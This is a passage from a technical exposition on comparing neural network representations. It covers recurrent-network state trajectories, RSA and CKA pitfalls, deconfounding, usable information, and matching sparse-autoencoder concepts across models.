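Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained the same kind of network to predict which letters could come next in a string. The strings were generated by an artificial grammar, which consisted of a few nodes joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. The researchers sorted the hidden states into a tree by their distances from one another. In a network with three hidden units, the large branches corresponded to the nodes of the grammar. States on the same large branch led to the same predictions, but smaller branches within it grouped them by the preceding letters. The researchers described the network as "shading" its states, meaning that earlier context slightly alters a state that otherwise represents the current position in the grammar.

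A second grammar tested whether a network could use such shading. Strings that began with T also ended with T, and strings that began with P ended with P. The same small grammar generated the letters in between in both cases, so a network with 15 hidden units had to retain the first letter through a stretch that contained no information about it. After training on 900,000 strings, the network predicted the correct last letter in 75% of test strings and the wrong one in 6.3%. In the rest, it did not clearly favour either letter. Its predictions were worse when the middle stretch was longer.

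In a variant of the experiment, the statistics of the middle stretches depended slightly on the initial letter. One arrow had a probability of 0.8 after an initial T, and a different arrow had that probability after an initial P. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that a network trained on these strings was right every time, even on the original strings, whose middle stretches had the same statistics after either letter.

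When two contexts call for identical predictions at every intermediate step, training pushes their hidden states together and can erase the small difference between them before it becomes useful at the final letter. If the context alters the intermediate predictions even a little, preserving the difference improves those predictions. The resulting states differed less between first letters at the same position in the middle stretch than between positions after the same first letter. Small differences in a network's states can therefore carry information needed many steps later.

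A recurrent network's states can also carry information that its predictions don't require. In the first grammar, the path to a node had no effect on the predictions, yet the states still reflected it. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found some path information even in untrained networks, because a recurrent network mixes its previous state into the next one whatever its weights are. Elman saw something similar with the sentence "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy". The correct predictions in the second relative clause do not depend on the first, but the two clauses occupied different places in the plot. The direction that separates them may still be useful in other sentences, where a clause interrupts the main one and depth affects the correct predictions.

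### Sugar in coffee and sugar in tea

Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network gives the clearest example of two trajectories that represent the same step in different contexts. Its inputs describe the object it is looking at and the object it is holding. Its outputs are actions such as "pick up", "pour" and "look at the spoon", and a simulated kitchen changes in response to each action. It has 50 hidden units. The network learned four versions of the coffee task, which vary in whether sugar goes in before or after cream and whether it comes from a packet or a bowl, and two versions of the tea task, which vary only in where the sugar comes from.

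Adding sugar from a packet takes the same 11 actions in both tasks, from looking at the packet to stirring. The inputs also match from the third step on. They differ in the first two steps because the network still holds a spoon in the coffee task and a teabag in the tea task, though Botvinick and Plaut describe the inputs as identical. An instruction unit can specify coffee or tea, but it is active only on the first step of the whole task.

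After the stirring step, the network's input represents a cup of brown liquid and a spoon in hand, whether the task is tea or coffee. For tea, the correct next actions are to put the spoon down and drink. For coffee, if cream has not yet been added, the correct next action is to look at the cream carton. Because the input is the same, only the hidden state can determine the choice. In 300 test runs, 100 of them without any instruction, the network always completed one of the sequences it had learned, so its hidden states must have contained the context.

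To see how, Botvinick and Plaut used multidimensional scaling, which places points on a flat page so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. The two sugar-adding trajectories had similar shapes but were slightly shifted from each other, as were the trajectories for adding cream before and after the sugar. Dissolved sugar is invisible in this kitchen, so the network has to retain whether it has already added any, and this information also appeared as a small shift.

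In a further simulation, the network acted as a waiter with three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful or two. This behaviour is hard to explain for theories that assign a separate processing unit to each routine. A single unit for adding sugar cannot vary the amount, while a separate unit for each customer would not capture what the routines have in common. For two spoonfuls, the network had to look at the bowl, scoop, look at the cup and pour, then repeat all four steps before stirring. It receives the same input after both pours, a view of the cup and an empty spoon in hand, but it should return to the bowl after the first and stir after the second. Its internal state therefore has to distinguish the first spoonful from the second, as well as record the current step and the customer.

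The retrained network made no errors on any of the three orders. Its trajectories before, during and after adding sugar were similar across customers, and the steps shared by the one-spoon and two-spoon versions had very similar states. In a continuous activation space, two versions of a routine can be nearly the same without being identical, so the network does not have to represent them as either one routine or two separate ones.

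### Noise and slips of action

If a small shift encodes the context, a small disturbance should be enough to make the network confuse one context with another. Botvinick and Plaut tested this by adding random noise to the hidden units after each action to model distraction. At low levels of noise, most errors occurred where one subtask had just ended and another was due to begin. Usually the network performed a subtask correctly but at the wrong point. It added sugar twice, skipped it, or put cream in the tea, much like the slips people make when they are distracted.

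A simplified calculation shows why noise would affect the context first. Suppose that two contexts are a distance of 1 apart in activation space, two steps are 3 apart, and the network changes its action halfway between two learned states. Noise of variance 0.10 on each of 50 units moves the state by about $\sqrt{50\times0.10}$, or 2.2, which is more than the distance between contexts, but most of that movement is in irrelevant directions. Along the line between two learned states, the standard deviation of the noise is only $\sqrt{0.10}$, or 0.32. Adding noise once therefore moves the state past the midpoint between contexts about 6% of the time, and past the midpoint between steps about once in a million times. Real errors are more complicated, because noise accumulates from step to step and the network's own dynamics partly correct it.

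As the noise increased, errors began to appear inside subtasks as well, which is consistent with this account. The proportion of actions that did not belong to any completed subtask rose from 0.01 at a noise variance of 0.10 to 0.58 at 0.50. Botvinick and Plaut compare this gradual breakdown with the behaviour of patients who lose the ability to carry out everyday routines after brain damage.

They also examined the states behind one common slip, in which the network adds sugar, then cream, then sugar again. They used two noise-free states from the end of the cream subtask as reference points, one from runs in which sugar had not yet been added and one from runs in which it had. The noisy states were on average closer to the "sugar added" reference on correct trials and closer to the "no sugar yet" reference on trials with the slip. The averages come from only ten trials of each kind, but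 the difference is in the direction the explanation requires.

This comparison uses distances in the whole space, which might seem to have the defect of every whole-space score. It avoids the defect because it compares two distances from the same point. For a noisy state $x$ and references $a$ and $b$,

$$\|x-a\|^2-\|x-b\|^2=2(b-a)^{\mathsf T}x+\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2.$$

Only the position of $x$ along the line from $a$ to $b$ affects the difference between its squared distances to $a$ and $b$, because movement at right angles to that line changes both equally. Comparing distances to two references that differ only in context therefore amounts to projecting the state onto a context direction, at least for that step.

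Botvinick and Plaut followed the same distances through the cream subtask and found that, on average, the states leading up to a slip were closer to the wrong reference than to the correct one several steps before the wrong action. Both contexts called for the same actions until the subtask ended, so this shift had no visible effect before then. The noise-free trajectories were closest together in the middle of the subtask. A single burst of noise there caused many errors at the next transition, while an equal burst at the end caused none. Botvinick and Plaut report that Botvinick and Bylsma (2004) found the same pattern in people interrupted while making coffee.

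How often the network confuses two states depends on how far apart they are and also on where between them the network changes its action. A plot of the two trajectories shows the distance but not where the action changes. Botvinick and Plaut held the input fixed at the end of sugar-adding in the tea task and moved the internal context gradually from its tea pattern towards its coffee pattern. The output for putting down the spoon weakened, and the output for looking at the cream carton strengthened until it was the larger of the two. When tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, this switch happened further from the tea pattern than when the two were equally common, and the odds of adding cream to tea were 0.02 instead of 0.07. When coffee had been five times as common, the switch happened nearer to the tea pattern and the odds rose to 0.15.

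### What a shifted trajectory leaves open

A scaling plot arranges points by their overall distances, so its axes do not correspond to directions in activation space. Elman's plots use known directions, along which a researcher can measure new states. The scaling plot of the sugar-adding steps shows that two trajectories are close together, but does not identify the subspace that holds the context.

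A flat plot may not even show whether a single line holds the context. Suppose that the coffee states at two steps are 4 units apart, and that the tea context moves each state by 1 unit, at right angles to the difference between the steps. In one network, the shift has the same direction at both steps, so a single line holds the context. In another, the shifts at the two steps are perpendicular to each other, so no single line does. In both networks, the coffee and tea states are 1 unit apart at each step, and the coffee state at one step is 4.12 units from the tea state at the other. Only the distance between the two tea states differs, at 4 units in the first network and 4.24 in the second. A flat plot that can only approximate many of the distances could easily hide a difference this small. Subtracting the coffee state from the tea state at every step, and checking whether the resulting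 arrows are parallel, would answer the question directly.

Botvinick and Plaut attribute the similar shapes of the trajectories to the identical inputs and actions in the two tasks. Identical inputs push the state of any recurrent network in similar ways, so some resemblance might appear even before training. Plotting the states of an untrained network on the same inputs would show how much of the resemblance comes from learning. Later studies of networks trained on many tasks compare the dynamics as well as the states.

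Botvinick and Plaut also drew the stronger conclusion that their network, which did the task without a built-in hierarchy, contained no schemas at all. In traditional theories of routine behaviour, schemas are stored representations of routines such as adding sugar, and higher-level schemas such as making coffee activate them in turn. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, compared the network with their own hierarchical model and argued, partly from additional simulations, that flexible behaviour does require explicit schemas and goals that causally control action. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that the critique had mistaken superficial details of the implementation for basic features of the theory and had underestimated what recurrent networks can compute. Cooper and Shallice (2006),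 in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, rejected that defence and questioned several of Botvinick and Plaut's adjustments to the model.

The plots cannot settle this dispute. A hierarchical code could have one unit that represents coffee or tea and a separate group of units that represents the steps of adding sugar. The coffee and tea trajectories would then have the same shape, with a constant shift between them. A rotation could spread this code over all the units without changing the scaling plot, because rotations preserve distances. Shifted trajectories are therefore compatible both with a distinct representation of the context and with one that is thoroughly entangled with the steps. The simulations show that training can produce hierarchically organised behaviour in a network whose architecture has no hierarchy. Whether such a network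 is flexible enough to explain human action depends on what it can do in new situations, which a plot of familiar routines does not test.

A visible shift also does not prove that the network uses it, since path information appears even in untrained networks. The evidence is better for the coffee and tea states. Moving the context from the tea pattern to the coffee pattern changed the action, so something in the difference between the two patterns affects the choice. But the manipulation moved the context along the entire difference, including any part that does not affect the choice. Finding the part that does requires removing or exchanging one subspace at a time.

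## How a dominant feature hides differences in networks trained on known features

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trajectories, so a plot of one network cannot show whether a similarity score is correct. Researchers can check a score by training networks on features they have chosen, such as the shape or colour of an object. They then know which features two networks both compute before they calculate their similarity.

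### Correlating tables of distances

Many of these experiments use representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. RSA characterizes a representation by the distances between its response patterns to different stimuli (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). It can therefore compare a brain with a model, or one species with another.

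To compare two networks, a researcher gives both the same inputs, calculates the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA}=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(d(x_i,x_j),\;d(y_i,y_j)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two networks' states for input $i$. The distance $d$ can be the ordinary distance between two points, or 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors.

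In the earlier example with two steps and two contexts, one network represents the step and the context, and the other represents the step and the combination pattern. The step has variance 10 in both networks, and the other patterns have variance 1. The four inputs form six pairs, two for each row of this table of squared distances:

| The two inputs differ in | Step-and-context network | Step-and-combination network |
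|---|---|---|
| Context only | 4 | 4 |
| Step only | 40 | 44 |
| Both | 44 | 40 |

The correlation between the two lists is 0.98. The networks differ in how they represent the context, but this only swaps 40 and 44, a small change compared with the gap between 4 and 40.

### Networks trained on shape or texture

An early test of this kind came from Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*. They generated 100,000 images of objects with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours in every combination. They then trained image classifiers to name one of these features while the other two varied independently. These are the RSA scores for some pairs of networks:

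| Pair of networks | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 | 0.615 to 0.632 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 | 0.542 to 0.702 |
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 | 0.394 to 0.420 |

RSA gave higher scores to networks trained on the same feature than to networks trained on different ones. But networks trained on different features resembled each other less than they resembled untrained networks, and two networks trained to recognise textures were less similar than two untrained networks. Although the scores may describe the distances accurately, they are a poor guide to how much the networks have learned in common.

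Hermann and Lampinen found that a linear classifier could recover colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of untrained networks well above chance. Random weights preserve some of the similarities between images, so two untrained networks can have similar representations because they received the same images.

In another experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could compute the easy feature. The hard feature was the exclusive-or (XOR) of two entries in the list, which is true when exactly one of them is 1. A network trained to output both features scored as very similar to a network trained to output only the easy one. CKA and RSA with a different distance measure gave much the same result, so the choice of score does not explain the similarity.

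XOR also shows how two networks can compute the same feature and still get a low score. Hermann and Lampinen describe two solutions that each use two hidden units. In one, a unit detects whether both inputs are 1, another detects whether at least one is, and the output is the difference between them. In the other, one unit responds only to 0 and 1, another responds only to 1 and 0, and the output is their sum. The squared distances between hidden states are:

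| Inputs compared | "Both" and "at least one" units | One unit for each valid pair |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Any other pair | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between these tables is −1, although the two networks always give the same answer. Each network discards a distinction that the other keeps. Larger networks probably contain some units of both kinds, which may be why real networks trained on XOR still have positive scores. There are fewer such alternatives for computing a linear feature, so separately trained networks tend to represent it more consistently.

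### Unequal variance for equally important features

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether a network gives a feature more variance because the feature matters more to its output. They trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to report two features: the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd or even, which is hard. The network learned to report both perfectly on new examples. Both features have the same role in the last hidden layer, because a linear readout turns each into one answer.

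The researchers measured a feature's strength as the fraction of the variance in the layer's activations that the feature's value can predict. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later review of these experiments, reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. The ratio is about ten to one, as in the step-and-context example, but here nearly half the variance is predicted by neither feature.

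The hard feature accounts for only a small share of the variance, but the network still uses it. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations predicted with the hard feature present and with it absent, then shifted every test state along that direction. This reversed the network's answer about the hard feature for every item and left its answers about the easy feature unchanged unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the easy feature took larger shifts. But a researcher who kept only the top two principal components would lose the hard feature. The network still reported the easy feature perfectly from those two, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

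RSA scores followed the variance. Two networks that computed the same pair of hard features scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. This matters for brain research, where scientists often use the similarity between two people's brain activity as an upper limit on how well a model could match it. Lampinen and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that a model could reach that limit without performing some of the computations that both people perform.

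The imbalance had two main causes. The first was that networks usually learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. The second was that a network can represent a hard feature in many ways, which partly explained the imbalance that remained. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of its relevant inputs.

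Other properties of the data had similar effects. Features present in 10% of examples took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output sequence tended to take up more variance just before the output.

The easy feature doesn't always dominate, which makes dominance harder to correct for. Residual networks (image classifiers with connections that skip layers) gave more variance to shape than to colour when trained on pictures of single objects, even though they learned colour first. In the small networks, combining dropout (randomly switching off units during training) with the common training algorithm Adam could give the hard feature slightly more variance than the easy one by the end of training.

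Weighting every direction equally doesn't solve the problem either, because the average would consist mostly of directions that don't affect the output. The small network has only two outputs, so, as Lampinen and colleagues note, all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour.

### The same function with different representations

Unequal variance can also make two networks with identical functions look different. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks that multiply an input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to produce hidden activations and then multiply these by $W_2$ to produce the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

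$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x=W_2W_1x.$$

If $Q$ stretches the hidden activations, the distances between inputs change but, as noted earlier, the output does not.

In the step-and-context network, for example, we could multiply the context unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The context's variance then rises from 1 to 100. The CKA between the original and stretched networks is

$$\frac{10\times10+1\times100}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{10^2+100^2}}=\frac{200}{1010}\approx0.20.$$

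Comparing step and context separately gives the right answer for this pair, and for the earlier pair that shared only the step:

| Pair of networks | CKA | Step | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step pattern, different second pattern | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Same two patterns, context stretched tenfold | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that minimises the error of such a two-layer network. Without other constraints, the hidden layer can take almost any form. In a task about the positions of items in a hierarchy, the hidden representations of one optimal solution trace the outline of an elephant. But if the weights must also be as small as possible, all optimal solutions share the same table of similarities between inputs. They also share a single table if the hidden activations and output weights must together be as small as possible, though it can be a different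 one. RSA therefore reliably indicates shared function only among networks under the same constraint.

Whether this is a practical problem depends on which solutions training produces. Braun and colleagues show that random errors in the weights favour solutions with small activations and small output weights. Errors in the output weights do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in the input weights do more damage when the output weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is a constant plus a multiple of

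$$\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2,$$

where $X$ contains all the inputs. Minimising this sum fixes the table of similarities. Noise in the inputs does not, and neither does a requirement to perform well on new data. Common training methods also tend to favour small weights, so ordinary networks may be more alike than the elephant suggests. The analysis shows how much freedom a network has, without estimating how often training uses it.

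Nonlinear networks can also change their activations without changing their predictions. Braun and colleagues adjusted a trained classifier of handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the whole training set did not change. They also added hidden units whose outgoing weights were zero, so the units had no effect on the output. Such units can mislead researchers even when they compare networks one feature at a time. If the units encoded ink colour, a researcher would find a colour subspace that the network never uses.

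### Removing the similarity of the inputs

If two untrained networks look alike because they received the same images, one remedy is to subtract whatever the images explain. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, start with the table $K$ of similarities between inputs in a network's hidden layer and the table $K^0$ of similarities between the raw inputs. They use linear regression to find the multiple of $K^0$ that best predicts $K$, and keep the remainder:

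$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

They do this for both networks and then calculate CKA or RSA from the remainders. (For CKA, they first remove the remainder's negative eigenvalues, so that it is a valid similarity matrix again.)

In a demonstration with 20 images, the first layers of two networks whose weights had been scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99. CKA was only 0.95 for a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images. After the correction, the scrambled networks scored 0.43 and the related networks scored 0.72.

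A larger test compared a network trained on one image collection with 50 networks trained on another, and counted how many pairs scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs scored higher under corrected CKA. Under ordinary CKA, none or 28% did, depending on how the researchers had randomised the weights. From the fifth block on, at most 4% did under corrected CKA. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers really differ, because the two collections contain different classes of objects. Alternatively, the correction may work less well in deeper layers because it assumes that input similarity has a linear effect, which becomes less plausible after many nonlinear layers.

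The correction also helped in a test with language models. Further training on a language more distant from English should change a model more. The correction raised the rank correlation between the languages' similarity and the models' similarity from −0.36 to 0.92. But it barely improved CKA as a predictor of which image classifiers would have similar accuracy on distorted pictures, raising that rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

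The correction removes a nuisance without isolating one aspect of the representation. We can estimate its effect on the small network with the easy and hard features. Suppose the 32 inputs are independent and each is 1 half the time. Then $K^0$ is a sum of 32 equally large parts, one for each input. The easy feature is one of these inputs, so the regression removes only 1/32, or about 3%, of its contribution. It removes nothing from the hard feature, which is uncorrelated with every individual input. If the easy feature began with ten times the variance of the hard one, it would still have 9.7 times as much and would dominate the corrected score too.

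The correction can also remove too much. If the task requires two networks to preserve the most prominent feature of the inputs, the regression removes the resulting similarity as if it were a confound. In the extreme case, where a hidden layer copies the inputs, the regression leaves nothing to compare.

A more targeted version would replace $K^0$ with a table built from one feature's labels. In the step-and-context example, removing the step this way leaves the context pattern in one network and the combination pattern in the other, and CKA falls from 0.99 to 0. This reveals the difference between the networks, but it requires knowing that the step is the dominant feature and having labels for it.

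### What one representation adds to another

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measure how much more we can learn about the input $X$ from representation $Z_2$ if we already have representation $Z_1$, instead of using distances. This amount is the conditional mutual information, $I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)$. If it is zero in both directions, the two representations contain the same information about the input. We need both directions because an early layer contains everything that a later layer computes from it, while the later layer may have discarded much of what the early one contains.

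This definition does not depend on how a network encodes the information. In the running example, either network's states are enough to identify which of the four inputs it received. The conditional information is therefore zero in both directions, even though one network has no linear code for the context.

Usable information addresses this by limiting the predictors to a chosen family $\mathcal V$, such as all linear classifiers. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$ be the lowest average prediction error, measured in bits, that any predictor in the family can achieve for a target $Y$ from representation $Z$. The information that $Z_2$ adds is then

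$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z_1)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z_1,Z_2).$$

Unlike the input correction, this method can isolate a named aspect by using it as the target. When the target is the context, a linear predictor given only the step-and-combination network does no better than a coin toss, an error of 1 bit. Adding the step-and-context network reduces the error to zero, so that network adds 1 bit. When the target is the step, neither network adds anything to the other.

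It loses that advantage when the target is the whole representation. In that case, Almudévar and Ortega measure how much of each representation's variance can be predicted from the other, and take the lower value. In the running example, linear predictors give 10/11, or 0.91, the same as ordinary regression, because the large step pattern again dominates the score.

The experiments included 58 image models and 12,459 comparisons between layers. In the fully connected networks, a version of the paper's measure that allowed only rotation and uniform rescaling was compared with three standard scores. It agreed most closely with CKA ($R^2$ = 0.937), followed by RSA (0.912) and SVCCA (0.650). On whole representations, the measure therefore gives much the same results as CKA.

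Measured similarity clearly depended on the choice of target. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained to sort images into 100 classes and tested whether a classifier built for one network would work on another's representation after a simple conversion. They repeated the test with the classes merged into 20 broader groups. Although the representations were unchanged, similarity was almost always at least as high for the broader groups. In theory, two networks that carry equivalent information about a detailed question must also do so for any question whose answer follows from the detailed one. Step and context do not follow from each other, so networks that agree about one may not agree about the other.

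Almudévar and Ortega also found that as whole-space similarity approached 1, the two networks in a pair almost always supported classification equally well. Many pairs with low similarity did too. The high-similarity result holds only close to 1, since the networks in the running example score 0.91 but differ completely on the context. They tested only the classifications the networks had learned, or merged versions of them, so the tests might not have revealed a missing minor feature.

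The result also depends on the family of predictors. Linear predictors miss nonlinear codes, but a very powerful predictor could compute the odd-or-even feature itself from a layer that only preserves the four relevant inputs. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the network had computed it. Even with a well-chosen family, the method measures all the information available in a layer, including information the network doesn't use, such as that held by units with no effect on the output.

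Most importantly, someone has to specify which aspect of the representations to compare. Lampinen and colleagues could find the missing variance of their hard features because they designed the task and could list every relevant input pattern. Nobody has such a list for a network trained on ordinary photographs or text.

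## Comparing separately trained models concept by concept

For a model trained on ordinary text or photographs, researchers have to extract a list of candidate aspects, called features or concepts, from its activations. They can then compare the lists from two models to look for concepts that occur in both, even though the models' units and axes do not correspond.

### Sparse autoencoders

For language models, the usual way to extract concepts is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $z_1,\dots,z_F$, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from them:

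$$\hat x=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F}z_i\,d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in activation space. Training brings $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping the number of active features small. Some autoencoders keep this number small by penalizing the total activation, while others, called TopK autoencoders, keep only the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero.

The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has units. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used a dictionary of 32,768 features for a layer of 512 units. The layer is thought to represent more features than it has units, and the autoencoder is meant to separate them.

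Each feature has an activation, which changes from input to input, and a direction, which stays fixed. Researchers can compare feature activations across models, as they can unit responses, but they can compare directions only within one model. They can, however, compare the angles and distances between directions in one model with those in another.

### How two language models arrange their features

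Lan and colleagues match features by their activations and then compare how the features' directions are arranged. They run the same text through both models and record every feature's activation at every token (a word or part of a word). They pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own. This requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

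Many of these pairs are poor, because some features have no real counterpart. Lan and colleagues discard features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers. They also discard pairs whose features share no keyword among their five most strongly activating tokens, and cases where several features share a partner. About 10 to 30% of the pairs usually remain.

They then put the directions of the remaining features into two tables, one for each model, with matching features in the same row, and compare the tables using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis. Each row holds the direction of one feature, rather than a network's response to one input as in the earlier comparisons, so the score measures whether the two models arrange the same concepts similarly relative to one another.

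Two models can agree on activations but differ in how their feature directions are arranged. Suppose both have features for anger, rage and joy that respond to exactly the same words. In one model, the directions for anger and rage are 30° apart and joy is perpendicular to both, while in the other all three are perpendicular to each other. Matching by activation would still pair the features perfectly. In practice, Lan and colleagues found sets of feature pairs with a mean activation correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only about 0.03.

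The comparisons covered two sizes of Pythia, two generations and two sizes of Gemma, and two versions of Llama 3. The middle layers generally matched best, and the first layers showed no significant similarity. Between layer 11 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and layer 21 of the 9-billion-parameter version, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Representational similarity analysis gave a lower score of 0.195, also far above its random level of 0.0004.

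These scores describe only the pairs that remained after filtering. In the Llama comparison, Lan and colleagues kept 7% of the pairs, and the SVCCA score was 0.3. The results are therefore evidence that the models share part of their feature spaces, as Lan and colleagues also interpret them. The results do not show how large that part is, because a discarded feature may have no counterpart or may have one that the matching missed.

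Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features on a single topic. For emotions, for example, they collected features that respond to words such as "rage". These are the SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each family, with the average score after shuffling the pairs within a group:

| Group | Pythia score | Pythia shuffled | Gemma score | Gemma shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
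| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Shuffling tests whether it matters which emotion feature in one model is paired with which emotion feature in the other. The pairing mattered for every group in the table except countries in Gemma, where 7% of shuffles scored at least as high as the real pairing. A second test replaced each group with the same number of randomly chosen features. Every group scored higher than these random sets, so group size alone does not explain the similarity.

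The shuffled scores also suggest that SVCCA measured only a small part of each arrangement. Two unrelated patterns over $n$ features have an average absolute correlation of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi(n-1))}$. This is 0.05 for the 228 time features in Pythia and 0.17 for its 24 emotion features, close to the shuffled scores in the table. The scores therefore look like correlations between a single pair of patterns. If SVCCA had kept most of the components, even shuffled pairs of the 24 emotion features would have scored close to 1, because the layers have far more than 24 units.

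If so, the 0.83 for emotions reflects the strongest contrast among the emotion features, perhaps between pleasant and unpleasant ones. The models could still differ on finer contrasts, such as anger versus fear. This would also help explain why representational similarity analysis, which uses the distances between all pairs of features, gave lower scores.

### Predicting one vision model's concepts from another

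Matching two models' concepts one by one can fail when the models divide the same information differently. One model may have a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while the other has a separate concept for each. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, avoid this problem by testing whether a concept from one model can be predicted from all of the other model's activations.

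They extract concepts one image class at a time. For the class "blue jay", they take the images that a model classifies as blue jays, cut them into patches and record the activations for each patch. They then approximate the resulting table $A_1$, which has one row per patch, as a product of two smaller tables:

$$A_1\approx U_1W_1.$$

Each row of $W_1$ is the direction of one concept, and the matching column of $U_1$ gives the strength of that concept in every patch. Each class has ten concepts. To see what a concept represents, a person looks at the patches where it is strongest, which might all show a blue jay's tail.

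The second model processes the same patches, giving a table of activations $A_2$. Linear regression finds the weights $M$ that best predict the first model's concept strengths, with a penalty that encourages it to use few units:

$$A_2M\approx U_1.$$

The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths. This is close to measuring usable information with a linear predictor, except that the targets come from the factorization and don't have to be named in advance. The score depends on which model is predicting which, because the second model may predict the first model's concepts better than the first predicts the second's.

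Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the method on a difference they had created. They trained two classifiers on photographs of birds, some of which had a small pink square added at a random position. For the first classifier, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of one species, the common eider, so it helped identify that species. For the second, it appeared on half the photographs of every species and gave no information about which species was shown. Both reached about 34% accuracy. The first classifier developed a concept for the pink square, and its similarity score from the second classifier was close to zero. Two other concepts for the eider class, one for the bird's black and white plumage and one for water in the background, had high scores.

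They then compared four pairs of models trained on ordinary photographs. Most concepts scored above 0.6, but in three of the pairs some concepts scored low even though they contributed substantially to one model's decisions. One network, for example, had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from the other network were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people near gym equipment. This suggests the other network encodes the equipment but has no linear code for the act of lifting it. This interpretation depends on how someone reads the pictures, whereas in the pink-square test the researchers knew what the concept was.

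To test whether such mismatches matter, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one column of $U_1$ with the values predicted from the second model. They rebuilt the first model's activations from the altered table and passed them to its classification layer. For comparison, they did the same with values predicted from the first model's own activations. Replacing a less similar concept changed the activations more, but it changed the outputs only if the concept was also important to the first model's decisions.

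This test measures how much the first model's decisions depend on concept information that a linear predictor cannot recover from the second model. It does not delete any concepts. A mismatch that affects the first model's decisions need not cause errors in the second, which may use other concepts to classify the same pictures correctly.

### Why good reconstruction does not identify shared concepts

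Since a sparse autoencoder can rebuild a model's activations accurately, it might seem that two accurate autoencoders would reveal what two models have in common. Dhimoila and colleagues show why this does not follow. They distinguish two kinds of agreement that researchers both call concept alignment. Let $E_A$ and $D_A$ be the encoder and decoder for model A, let $E_B$ and $D_B$ be those for model B, and let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the two models' activations for the same input. Translation means that B's decoder can rebuild B's activations from A's features. Concept consistency means that both encoders produce the same list of feature activations:

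$$D_B(E_A(x_A))\approx x_B,\qquad E_A(x_A)\approx E_B(x_B).$$

Reconstruction requires only that $D_A(E_A(x_A))\approx x_A$, and likewise for B. Neither condition involves the other model, so the same concept can be feature 12 in one dictionary and feature 31 in the other without making either reconstruction worse. In a linear autoencoder, the decoder can also undo any reversible mixing of the features, as the output weights do in the two-layer networks of Braun and colleagues, so every such mixture reconstructs the activations equally well. Requiring sparse activations rules out most mixtures, but it does not fix the order of the features.

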